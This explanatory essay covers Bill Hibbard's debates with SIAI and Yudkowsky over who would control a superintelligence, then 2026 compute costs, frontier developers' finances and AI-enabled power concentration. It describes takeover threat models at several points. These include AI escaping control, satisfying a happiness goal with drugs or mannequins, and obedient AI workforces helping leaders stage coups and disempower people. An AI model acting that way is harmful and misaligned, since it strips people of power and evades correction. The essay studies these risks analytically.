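# Who would control a superintelligent AI: the wealthy and powerful, and the limits of small safety organisations

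## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Older texts use the term "singularity-level" AI, after the singularity, the point at which minds smarter than people start changing the world in ways people cannot predict. A superintelligence might escape all human control, which Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, calls the technical risk. Or it might stay under control and let a small group of humans dominate everyone else, which he calls the political risk. The political risk would come about through "capture", in which a small group gains control of an AI's goals and use through its wealth or office, for its own benefit.

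Hibbard thinks the political problem is the harder of the two. He explained why in spring 2003, in a dispute with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American charity that hoped to settle the matter through good research.

### Why SIAI thought a few careful researchers could decide the outcome

SIAI, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was an early safety organisation (a body, usually a small non-profit, whose main purpose is to make advanced AI safe). Its research fellow, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out its position in June 2001 in the near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The paper defines a Friendly AI as one advanced enough to make plans in the real world, whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI, once it had matured, to give its programmers' morality no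 more weight than anyone else's, rather than be an obedient tool.

Yudkowsky's case for the importance of one small project began with self-improvement. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at making the next improvement, which might lead to very fast progress, called an intelligence explosion. People on the mailing lists of the time called a sudden explosion a "hard takeoff" and a gradual one a "soft takeoff". After a hard takeoff, the first AI to undergo it would be far ahead of everything else, and its character would strongly affect what happened next. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman intelligence would be enormously powerful even before it had any special machinery. He gave the example of a mind that could work out how proteins fold. It could order custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories and develop molecular-scale engineering about as fast as the laboratories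 could deliver.

Yudkowsky argued that the cleverest team would create AI first. In his model, the intelligence that researchers need to create AI starts far above human level and falls slowly as computers get faster, because computing power can substitute for insight. AI arrives when the required intelligence falls to the level of the cleverest team. That team would also be the most likely to understand Friendliness, and he expected caution to slow it only slightly, because the work on Friendliness would take less than a tenth as much effort as the rest.

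He acknowledged that this picture depended on assumptions about computing power and funding. If computing power became so plentiful that insight hardly mattered, a project that skimped on Friendliness could overtake the others, and humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects but not a hundred. If differences in funding mattered more than differences in intelligence, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Hibbard's critique starts from a case very close to the second.

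In the same book, Yudkowsky rejected regulation. He expected Congress to choose rules that sounded absolute, such as commands that the AI could never override, and he thought these would be "completely unworkable". He also doubted that a court could verify compliance with better rules. He argued that a law could order programmers to write modular code, but a programmer who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred what he called selective support, which means speeding up the development of technology one likes, because it brings some benefit before its supporters have any political power. SIAI therefore had its own Friendly AI project and tried to persuade other projects to accept the theory.

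He briefly answered the worry that the singularity would benefit only the rich. He wrote that this would require a slow singularity without a Friendly AI, because a Friendly superintelligence would not care how much money anyone had. He imagined it offering everyone alive the choice between an equal share of the Solar System and staying on Earth.

### Hibbard's five premises

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted a response to two mailing lists, AGI and SL4. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four objections, and the first was that SIAI had overlooked politics. Two more fed into it. SIAI's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, and they left it to "programmers" to choose the values that would guide a young AI until it was clever enough to work out what Friendliness meant. A wealthy organisation, Hibbard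 objected, could fill both gaps to suit itself. (His fourth objection, about whether SIAI had the right theory of intelligence, has little bearing on who controls the result.)

Hibbard wrote in paragraphs and did not number his steps. In order, they come to this:

1. The strongest AI will run on machines that only the wealthy can own. Hibbard contrasted the $5,000 computer on a researcher's desk with the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations.
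2. The owners, and not the researchers who work for them, will set its goals. Corporations will give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments will give theirs political and military power.
3. Control of it will bring power over everyone else. Hibbard expected the singularity to change power relations completely, and he thought the dangerous AIs would be the ones able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.
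4. Breakthroughs by individuals will reach wealthy organisations all the same. Researchers will publish them, produce them for hire or sell them, or a government will seize them, as Hibbard said had happened in cryptography in the 1970s.
5. So only public pressure acting through law can protect the rest. Hibbard called for a public movement strong enough to force regulation on the owners, with an agency to monitor AI development.

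On 29 May 2003, three weeks into the quarrel, Hibbard gave a shorter version of the argument. He wrote that some wealthy and powerful institution will create the singularity, and that the result will have that institution's values.

On this argument, wealthy organisations will own the strongest AI because the machines are costly (premise 1) and ideas spread (premise 4). Both premises are needed. If a small group could keep the decisive idea to itself, the rich would have powerful computers but would not know how to build the AI. If ordinary computers were enough, the group could build the AI in its own office, and so could anyone else who had the idea. The conclusion that a safety organisation cannot settle matters by being clever also needs only these two premises, and no assumption about anyone's motives.

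The argument for capture also needs premise 2, that owners set the AI's goals. This premise fails if employees or a binding charter stop the owner from choosing the goals. It also fails if nobody knows how to give an AI the goals they intend, in which case the danger is technical. Getting from capture to domination requires premise 3 as well. Without it, the owners of AI would be very rich people like those we already have, and existing political institutions might be enough to constrain them.

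Premise 5 is really a conclusion, and it follows from the other four only if we also assume that nothing else would restrain the owners, including their rivalry with each other and the consciences of their engineers. It also fits awkwardly with premise 2, because it relies on government for protection while premise 2 includes governments among the owners to be feared. A government left to itself would be another powerful institution, so Hibbard relied on a democratic government controlled by an aggressive public movement, modelled on the consumer and environmental movements.

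Some of the vocabulary has changed since 2003. The processing power in premise 1 is now called compute, a term that also covers the chips, and an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day is called a frontier developer. Premise 4 now has to cover trained models as well as ideas. A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Premise 3 depends largely on a developer's lead, meaning how far it is ahead of the next one in months or in capability, and on exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can use or match.

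### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that owners and the public would have nothing to fight over. He argued that an AI worth building must be able to improve morally, as people and civilisations do, and must represent the species rather than any one person or period. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would, he claimed, also know how to give it a fair and representative set. He thought fair arrangements were easy to devise but a design that works at all was very hard to find. In his view, anyone who believes that AIs simply do what they are told, and that the main question is therefore who gives the orders, lacks the understanding to take over the world and might well destroy it by accident. He therefore described people who fight over an AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit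 suicide".

He responded to Hibbard's point about hardware in the same way. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough power people might produce an AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing, but nobody could produce Friendliness by brute force.

Yudkowsky makes two claims in this reply. The first is technical, that the skill needed to control an AI's values at all would be enough to give it good ones. This might be true, but it leaves open which values the person with the skill would choose. The second is about character. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone able to master the skill would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. But Hibbard had already placed the choice with the employer, so the researcher's character would not settle it. As for whether SIAI itself might sell its discoveries, Yudkowsky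 said that it was a non-profit, that he was not for sale at any price, and that he controlled only his own choices.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he believed lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied to each in turn on 11 May 2003.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means grasping the long-term effects of what one does |
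| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on hardware and on efficient algorithms, and powerful organisations will have the essential algorithms |
| There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI | He assumed no such thing; his book deals with how AIs evolve and how to train young ones |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything | He never said that building safe AI is easy |
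| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | The public expects this of nuclear regulators; it will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe |
| Officials can understand the choices at stake, and society's conflict of interest with the owners matters more than the owners' greater competence | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

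Most of the disagreement is about the last row. Yudkowsky allowed that he might dismiss the whole matter as ordinary politics if the AIs were ordinary programs with large social effects, incapable of rapid self-improvement, but those were not the AIs he worried about.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, attributed the dispute to different assumptions about speed, since only a soft, or gradual, takeoff would leave time for regulation and peer review. SIAI had a hard takeoff in mind and Hibbard a soft one, while Goertzel expected something in between, which did little to reassure him. Hibbard, replying on 26 May 2003, largely agreed. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away, and that the singularity would come years or decades after the first intelligent machines because good judgement takes long experience to learn. He granted that regulation would be too late if the change came too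 quickly for the public and government to react. If there was time, he expected frightened voters to insist that AI be either prohibited or regulated, and he thought prohibition technically impossible. The case for law (premise 5) therefore depends on the pace of progress, while the other four premises mostly do not.

### Congress or SIAI?

The argument then turned to democracy. Hibbard had written that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, and Yudkowsky had added that the same goes for the good intentions and competence of governments. "Absolutely," Hibbard answered. He had never claimed that politics would guarantee safety, only that without a broad political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing".

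On 26 May Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said no advocate of regulation had yet been able to name one. Hibbard offered a draft, which mainly required any powerful learning machine to start with human happiness as its only value. The machine would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a drug could satisfy such a machine, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He said the rule would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people with dolls. He took the draft as an example of what democracy would produce. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote on 29 May 2003, adding that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

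Hibbard answered the next day that a truly intelligent machine would not be so stupid. It would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice in this simple way, and that this had never given him the idea of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. As for Congress, he thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

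Neither man clearly won this exchange. If Yudkowsky was right about the mannequins, a rule that sounds humane can be fatal, and a legislature might pass it. But Hibbard's draft was a first attempt on a mailing list, and he had said beforehand that professionals would need to refine it. Yudkowsky could not offer a finished alternative either, since he had conceded on 10 May that his theory was incomplete and that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe if it was run by people who lacked deep understanding.

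Others on the list were blunter about the voters. Samantha Atkins (2003), whose message Hibbard singled out, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard called this contempt and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He added a warning to his critique that movements which claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people have always brought misery once in power. He wanted the public involved not only for safety but also because people resist changes that others force on them, so he thought anyone who respects humanity enough to want it safe should also want its consent.

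### The second critique

A year later, SIAI had a new proposal for a superintelligence's goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the AI work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes agree. He called programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and said they should avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting values. Asked what would happen if terrorists wrote an AI, he replied that he worried more about brilliant, well-meaning researchers with millions in venture capital. He thought either group would wipe out humanity through incompetence, and that the researchers were far more likely to do so first.

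Yudkowsky also invented a character called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. He asked whether careful AI projects would have anything to fight over, leaving aside careless projects and those run by people like Dennis, and said he did not know. Hibbard thought that people like Dennis were the problem and that they had the money.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the new theory still "discounts pre-singularity politics". If people stayed out of politics, he argued, the only route to a friendly AI was for SIAI to build one first, in competition with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If SIAI did come first, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they carried on or published. Yudkowsky's system was supposed to shut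 itself down safely if humanity's wishes proved too confused to combine, but Hibbard pointed out that this would not stop another group from building a superintelligence by other means.

In May 2006, Hibbard reduced the argument to a dilemma in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government.

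### The 2012 dialogue

Between April and July 2012, Hibbard discussed the matter again in a long written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director. The tone was friendlier and their positions were closer, but the main difference remained. Hibbard was more worried about an AI that knows the values of its wealthy and powerful masters and dominates everyone else on their behalf. He was less worried about one that exterminates people because it cannot learn what they value, since he argued that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn human values.

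Muehlhauser accepted the last point but said it did not help much, because being able to learn human values is different from being motivated to act on them. He argued that countless possible goals would lead a superintelligence to do away with humans, and compared finding a safe one on the first try to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard replied that every reasonable person ranks human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so any sensible way of combining people's preferences would rule it out. Muehlhauser disagreed. He wrote that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the way things are now, so long as it came without much suffering. Even if a rule plainly forbade extinction, he argued, the AI would still have to interpret what counts as a human, and it might do so with great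 power and no common sense. He mentioned futures in which people survive lobotomised or in zoos.

Hibbard and Muehlhauser did not resolve their disagreement, which Hibbard put down to different intuitions. He said that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem. But they largely agreed about the political risk. Muehlhauser was very worried about AIs built to serve a narrow group, and just as worried about altruists who build an AI for everyone but fail to take unintended consequences seriously. He could not say which problem was harder. In 2003, by contrast, Yudkowsky had treated a narrow group as a threat only because it would make mistakes in building the AI.

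The two men also agreed that the struggle for wealth and power drives AI forward and makes it very hard to slow down. Hibbard thought slowing it was impossible, but Muehlhauser saw two ways it might happen. A few leading researchers might change their minds about the work, as some physicists had about nuclear weapons, or governments might come to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he saw that this could set off an arms race. Both wanted a better-informed public. Muehlhauser doubted that voters could make wise decisions about anything so complicated, and suspected that experts might do no better. Hibbard found the lack of wisdom frustrating too, but he pointed to what the environmental, civil rights and arms control movements had achieved with the same public. He told Muehlhauser that even someone who cared only about the technical risk would end up needing politics,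 because once somebody knew how to build a safe AI, someone would still have to make the builders use the design.

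## Does building the most capable AI take great wealth?

When Hibbard compared a $5,000 desktop with a $5 billion computer in 2003, nobody had built a computer that cost $5 billion. His first premise, that only the wealthy can own the machines that run the strongest AI, was therefore a forecast. It has come true for the most capable AI of any given year. But the cost of matching a given level of ability falls so fast that a modest organisation can often afford it a few years later.

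### Where the money goes

Most of the money goes on compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. By that estimate, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for developing models, $2.7 billion on compute for running them for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff, data and everything else.

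The best-known expense is the final training run, in which a developer produces the model it will release. Epoch AI estimates a run's cost by dividing the number of calculations by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in the main phase of training they reach only 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed. For example, a run of 10^26 calculations on Nvidia's H800 chip, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, would need between 80 million and 190 million chip-hours and cost between $160 million and $375 million. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practises tasks and learns from its score, uses the chips even less efficiently, at 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed.

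Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed runs and models they never release. Epoch AI has estimated that these other costs made up most of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Companies that imitate the leading developer spend less, partly because they can skip many of the failures.

Running a finished model takes chips, and running more copies at the same time takes more chips. A group that got a leading model's weights for free would still have to pay for them. Meta has told investors that its Muse model takes a great deal of compute to run, though the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

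Data and staff are expensive too. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. R&D World, a trade magazine, found that this was more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent.

### From $5 billion to $40 billion

The nearest thing to Hibbard's $5 billion computer is the AI data centre, a group of buildings full of specialised chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a site in Indiana where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch estimates that the site has cost $39.3 billion so far and will have cost $72.9 billion by early 2028. The cost so far is almost eight times Hibbard's figure, or a little over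 four times after allowing for inflation. The site's computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800.

Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, as the largest AI data center, a position New Carlisle used to hold. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns Colossus 2, and Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft own the next four largest. In *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI estimated the site's cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had 946 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, it would now cost about $47 billion. These are outside estimates, based largely on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even with an error of that size, none of these sites would be close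 to affordable for a charity.

The companies that build data centres are spending at a rate with few precedents. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter.

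Even these companies can no longer pay for it all out of earnings. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that the four and Oracle together invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash. Investment exceeded cash from operations for the first time in records going back to 2011.

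OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so their plans appear as contracts and joint ventures. OpenAI's Stargate programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank is meant to reach ten gigawatts of capacity, roughly ten times the size of New Carlisle. Quartz reported that by May 2026 it had plans for about seven, at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, lists seven compute contracts worth $630 billion by Tully's count. Anthropic must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

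Contracts like these are also large financial risks, because a developer has to order capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth in demand by a single year could bankrupt the company.

### Five developers and their backers

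Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX each own one of these outright. OpenAI and Anthropic began without a rich parent company and raised money from investors. Anthropic raised USD 81.3 billion in its November listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which also gives OpenAI's latest reported revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the sum SpaceX raised in June.

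| Developer | Owner or main backers | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | $195–205 billion of capital spending expected in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | $135–145 billion of capital spending expected in 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | $75 billion from SpaceX's stock market listing |
| OpenAI | Microsoft and other investors, alongside a non-profit foundation | Revenue running at $50 billion a year in October 2026 |
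| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and other investors | $141 billion raised before its listing and $81.3 billion in it |

Anthropic is the best evidence against a strict reading of Hibbard's premise, because it shows that a new group can reach the frontier without starting rich or owning the machines. Amodei and six colleagues founded it in 2021 after working at OpenAI, and they did not own billion-dollar computers. The company still rents most of its compute and infrastructure, on which it spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $482 million on capital investment.

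But Anthropic had to persuade rich organisations to pay. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. They also sell it compute, as does Microsoft, and all three sell Claude to their customers alongside rival models. In a deal described by Epoch AI, lenders provided roughly $35 billion for chips that Anthropic will use, and the chipmaker Broadcom conditionally backed much of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. A charity could not borrow on those terms, because it has neither the expected revenue nor a guarantor.

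OpenAI is similarly dependent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs for 2025. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and one of its main investors.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer could therefore find chips to rent, but renting enough of them would cost billions of dollars a year. Hibbard's premise still holds in a looser form. The strongest AI goes to organisations that can either pay for the machines or convince somebody wealthy that they will earn the money back.

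### Matching old abilities gets cheaper

The price of a given level of AI performance falls every year. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a chosen score on each of several tests. That price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the test and the score.

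*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, found a slower but still very rapid fall in prices, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips, and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To separate these from better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many companies compete to offer, and then adjusted for the falling price of hardware. They found that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of compute can achieve, improved by a factor of about 3 a year.

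These prices are for using a model, but a group that wants to build its own must pay to train it. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Chips also deliver roughly 30% more computing per dollar each year. Combining the two gives a central estimate that the cost of training to a given level of performance falls by a factor of a little under 4 each year.

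A small group might not get the full benefit of this improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the period's innovations on small models and could account for only a small fraction of the estimated gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, and they concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If the advantage of newer methods also grows with compute, the developers with the most compute benefit most from them.

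### How long would a charity need to catch up?

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model today and a charity has $20 million to match it. The cost must fall by a factor of 50 before the charity can afford to do so. The wait in years is the logarithm of 50 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 each year, the charity can match the model after about 2.4 years. If it falls by a factor of 3, the wait is about 3.6 years.

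The leading developers will not have stood still. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year. If both trends continued, this is how far the frontier would have moved when the charity caught up with the old model:

| | Cost falls 5 times a year | Cost falls 3 times a year |
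|---|---|---|
| Charity matches today's $1 billion model | after 2.4 years | after 3.6 years |
| Growth in the largest data centre's capacity by then | about 18 times | about 70 times |
| Growth in a leading developer's compute spending by then | about 30 times | about 140 times |

The gap would be wider than the growth in hardware suggests, because the leading developers can use the better algorithms too, and they invent many of them.

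A charity with a fixed budget would also fall further behind each year. Suppose the leading model costs $4 billion next year. Matching it on $20 million would take 3.3 years at the faster rate of decline and 4.8 years at the slower one, so the wait grows by about a year with each new model. To keep the wait constant, the charity would have to quadruple its budget every year, as the leading model's cost does, from $20 million to $1.28 billion in three years.

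Spending cannot keep quadrupling every year for very long, and the companies paying for it are already borrowing. If the cost of a leading model levelled off at $1 billion, the charity would stay between 2.4 and 3.6 years behind. How much that delay matters depends on what the owners could do with their AI in the meantime.

### The objection from DeepSeek

The best-known challenge to this view came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer little known in the West until its models drew wide attention in January 2025. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) described a model that performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. If a model near the frontier could be built for so little, a charity could afford to build one.

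The same technical report says that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also covers only the rent for the hours used, so it is a poor guide to the cost of setting up such an organisation. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export. SemiAnalysis (2025), a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed that number, and it may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be $160 million.

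Amodei (2025) gave a different reply in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, much less than people supposed. He argued that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models from seven to ten months earlier, at about the cost expected from the usual yearly decline. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But his account fits the trend in training costs, and DeepSeek's own figures do not contradict it.

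DeepSeek therefore shows that an able group with a rich backer can follow the leaders closely while spending much less. A follower can learn from published methods and perhaps from distillation, but both depend on someone else having built a stronger model first. DeepSeek is weaker evidence that a group without such a backer could overtake the leaders.

### What safety organisations have to spend

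Estimates of what the AI safety field spends are few and rough. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) found that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder in the field, gave about $46 million in 2023.

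Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. The safety field has grown since its spending was estimated, but even if all safety organisations together now spent $500 million a year, ten times Hilton's figure, that would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure for only about ten days. Developers also have their own safety teams, whose budgets might add substantially to the total, but the developers decide how to spend that money.

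Donations to AI safety could increase sharply. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the price of its listing, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Nobody knows how much of this will go to the field, or when. Even a small share would be many times what the field has received so far, and it would come from people who own part of a frontier developer.

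## How would control of such an AI become power over everyone else?

The people who own today's largest companies are very rich, but they have to obey the law, and voters can change it. Hibbard's second and third premises imply that a superintelligence would end this arrangement. Its owners would choose its goals, and controlling it would give them power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, divide that outcome into three steps. A small group gains power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches itself so firmly that nobody can contest or reverse what it has done.

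Wealth alone would not be enough to complete all three steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the existing ways to correct it fail. The usual explanation is that rulers and owners would no longer need other people.

### Why rulers need other people

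A dictator cannot run a country by himself. He needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his orders, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. They can work slowly, strike, desert or refuse, so he has to offer them something in return for their help.

Political scientists often describe a coup as a coordination problem, in which each soldier has to guess what the others will do. In an established democracy, soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to its institutions, so plotters find few supporters. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research directions, loyal AI would let a leader avoid this problem, because he would not need to win anyone over.

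Owners also need people to work for them. 80,000 Hours' longer article *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run. The leaders of organisations that large have to convince many people that the work is at least acceptable.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the relationship between people and an AI with its own goals as a bargaining problem. People can secure the share of resources they need only while that share is smaller than the AI's dependence on them plus what it would lose in a conflict. As the dependence ends, the AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero. The same reasoning fits a human owner whose AI does everything that workers and soldiers used to do. Other people would then have to rely on what the owner would lose in a conflict,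 the owner's concern for them, and any laws that still bound the owner after they had lost their leverage.

### A million workers, or ten billion

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how someone could use AI to seize power. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which was far beyond any system that existed at the time.

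They estimate how many copies of such an AI one company could run by 2030. They assume that the company has enough chips for 10^23 arithmetic operations a second, and that an AI equivalent to one person needs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, a range based on estimates for the human brain. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of copies:

- 10^23 / 10^17 = 10^6, or 1 million copies
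- 10^23 / 10^13 = 10^10, or 10 billion copies

The copies could work day and night, about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so they would do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. The low figure is a little over three times Amazon's staff, and the high one is more than ten times the number of people with jobs worldwide.

Uncertainty about the brain accounts for the entire 10,000-fold range. The estimate also assumes that AI will use its operations as efficiently as a brain does. If it needed a thousand times as many, the company could run between 1,000 and 10 million copies. Nvidia's H800 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, so to reach 10^23 the company would need the equivalent of 100 million of them running at full speed, with none set aside for training new models. By the same arithmetic, the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model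 could run between 20 and 200,000 copies. The size of the workforce therefore depends on who owns the chips, as we would expect from Hibbard's first premise.

An AI would also need robots to do many jobs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025, which mass production might bring below $1. But the robots would have to improve a great deal before they could replace people at every task.

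### AI that obeys only its leaders

A large AI workforce would be most dangerous if it answered to one person. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because many people will want AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority over their institutions and good reasons to want obedient AI, even if they have no plan to seize power.

In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but management successfully argues that this would harm productivity. In another, a country that fears war hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody specifies what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Even a careful designer might struggle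 to say what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

These scenarios are relevant to premise 2, that owners set the AI's goals. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after the singularity, supports the premise by arguing that a company always has an interest in telling its AI to follow the company, and a government has an interest in telling it to follow the government. But Hibbard was too specific in expecting companies to give their AIs only the goal of profit. Anthropic has published a rule that its models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI has one against eroding civic participation. These rules show that owners can choose broader goals, but the owners wrote the rules and could change them.

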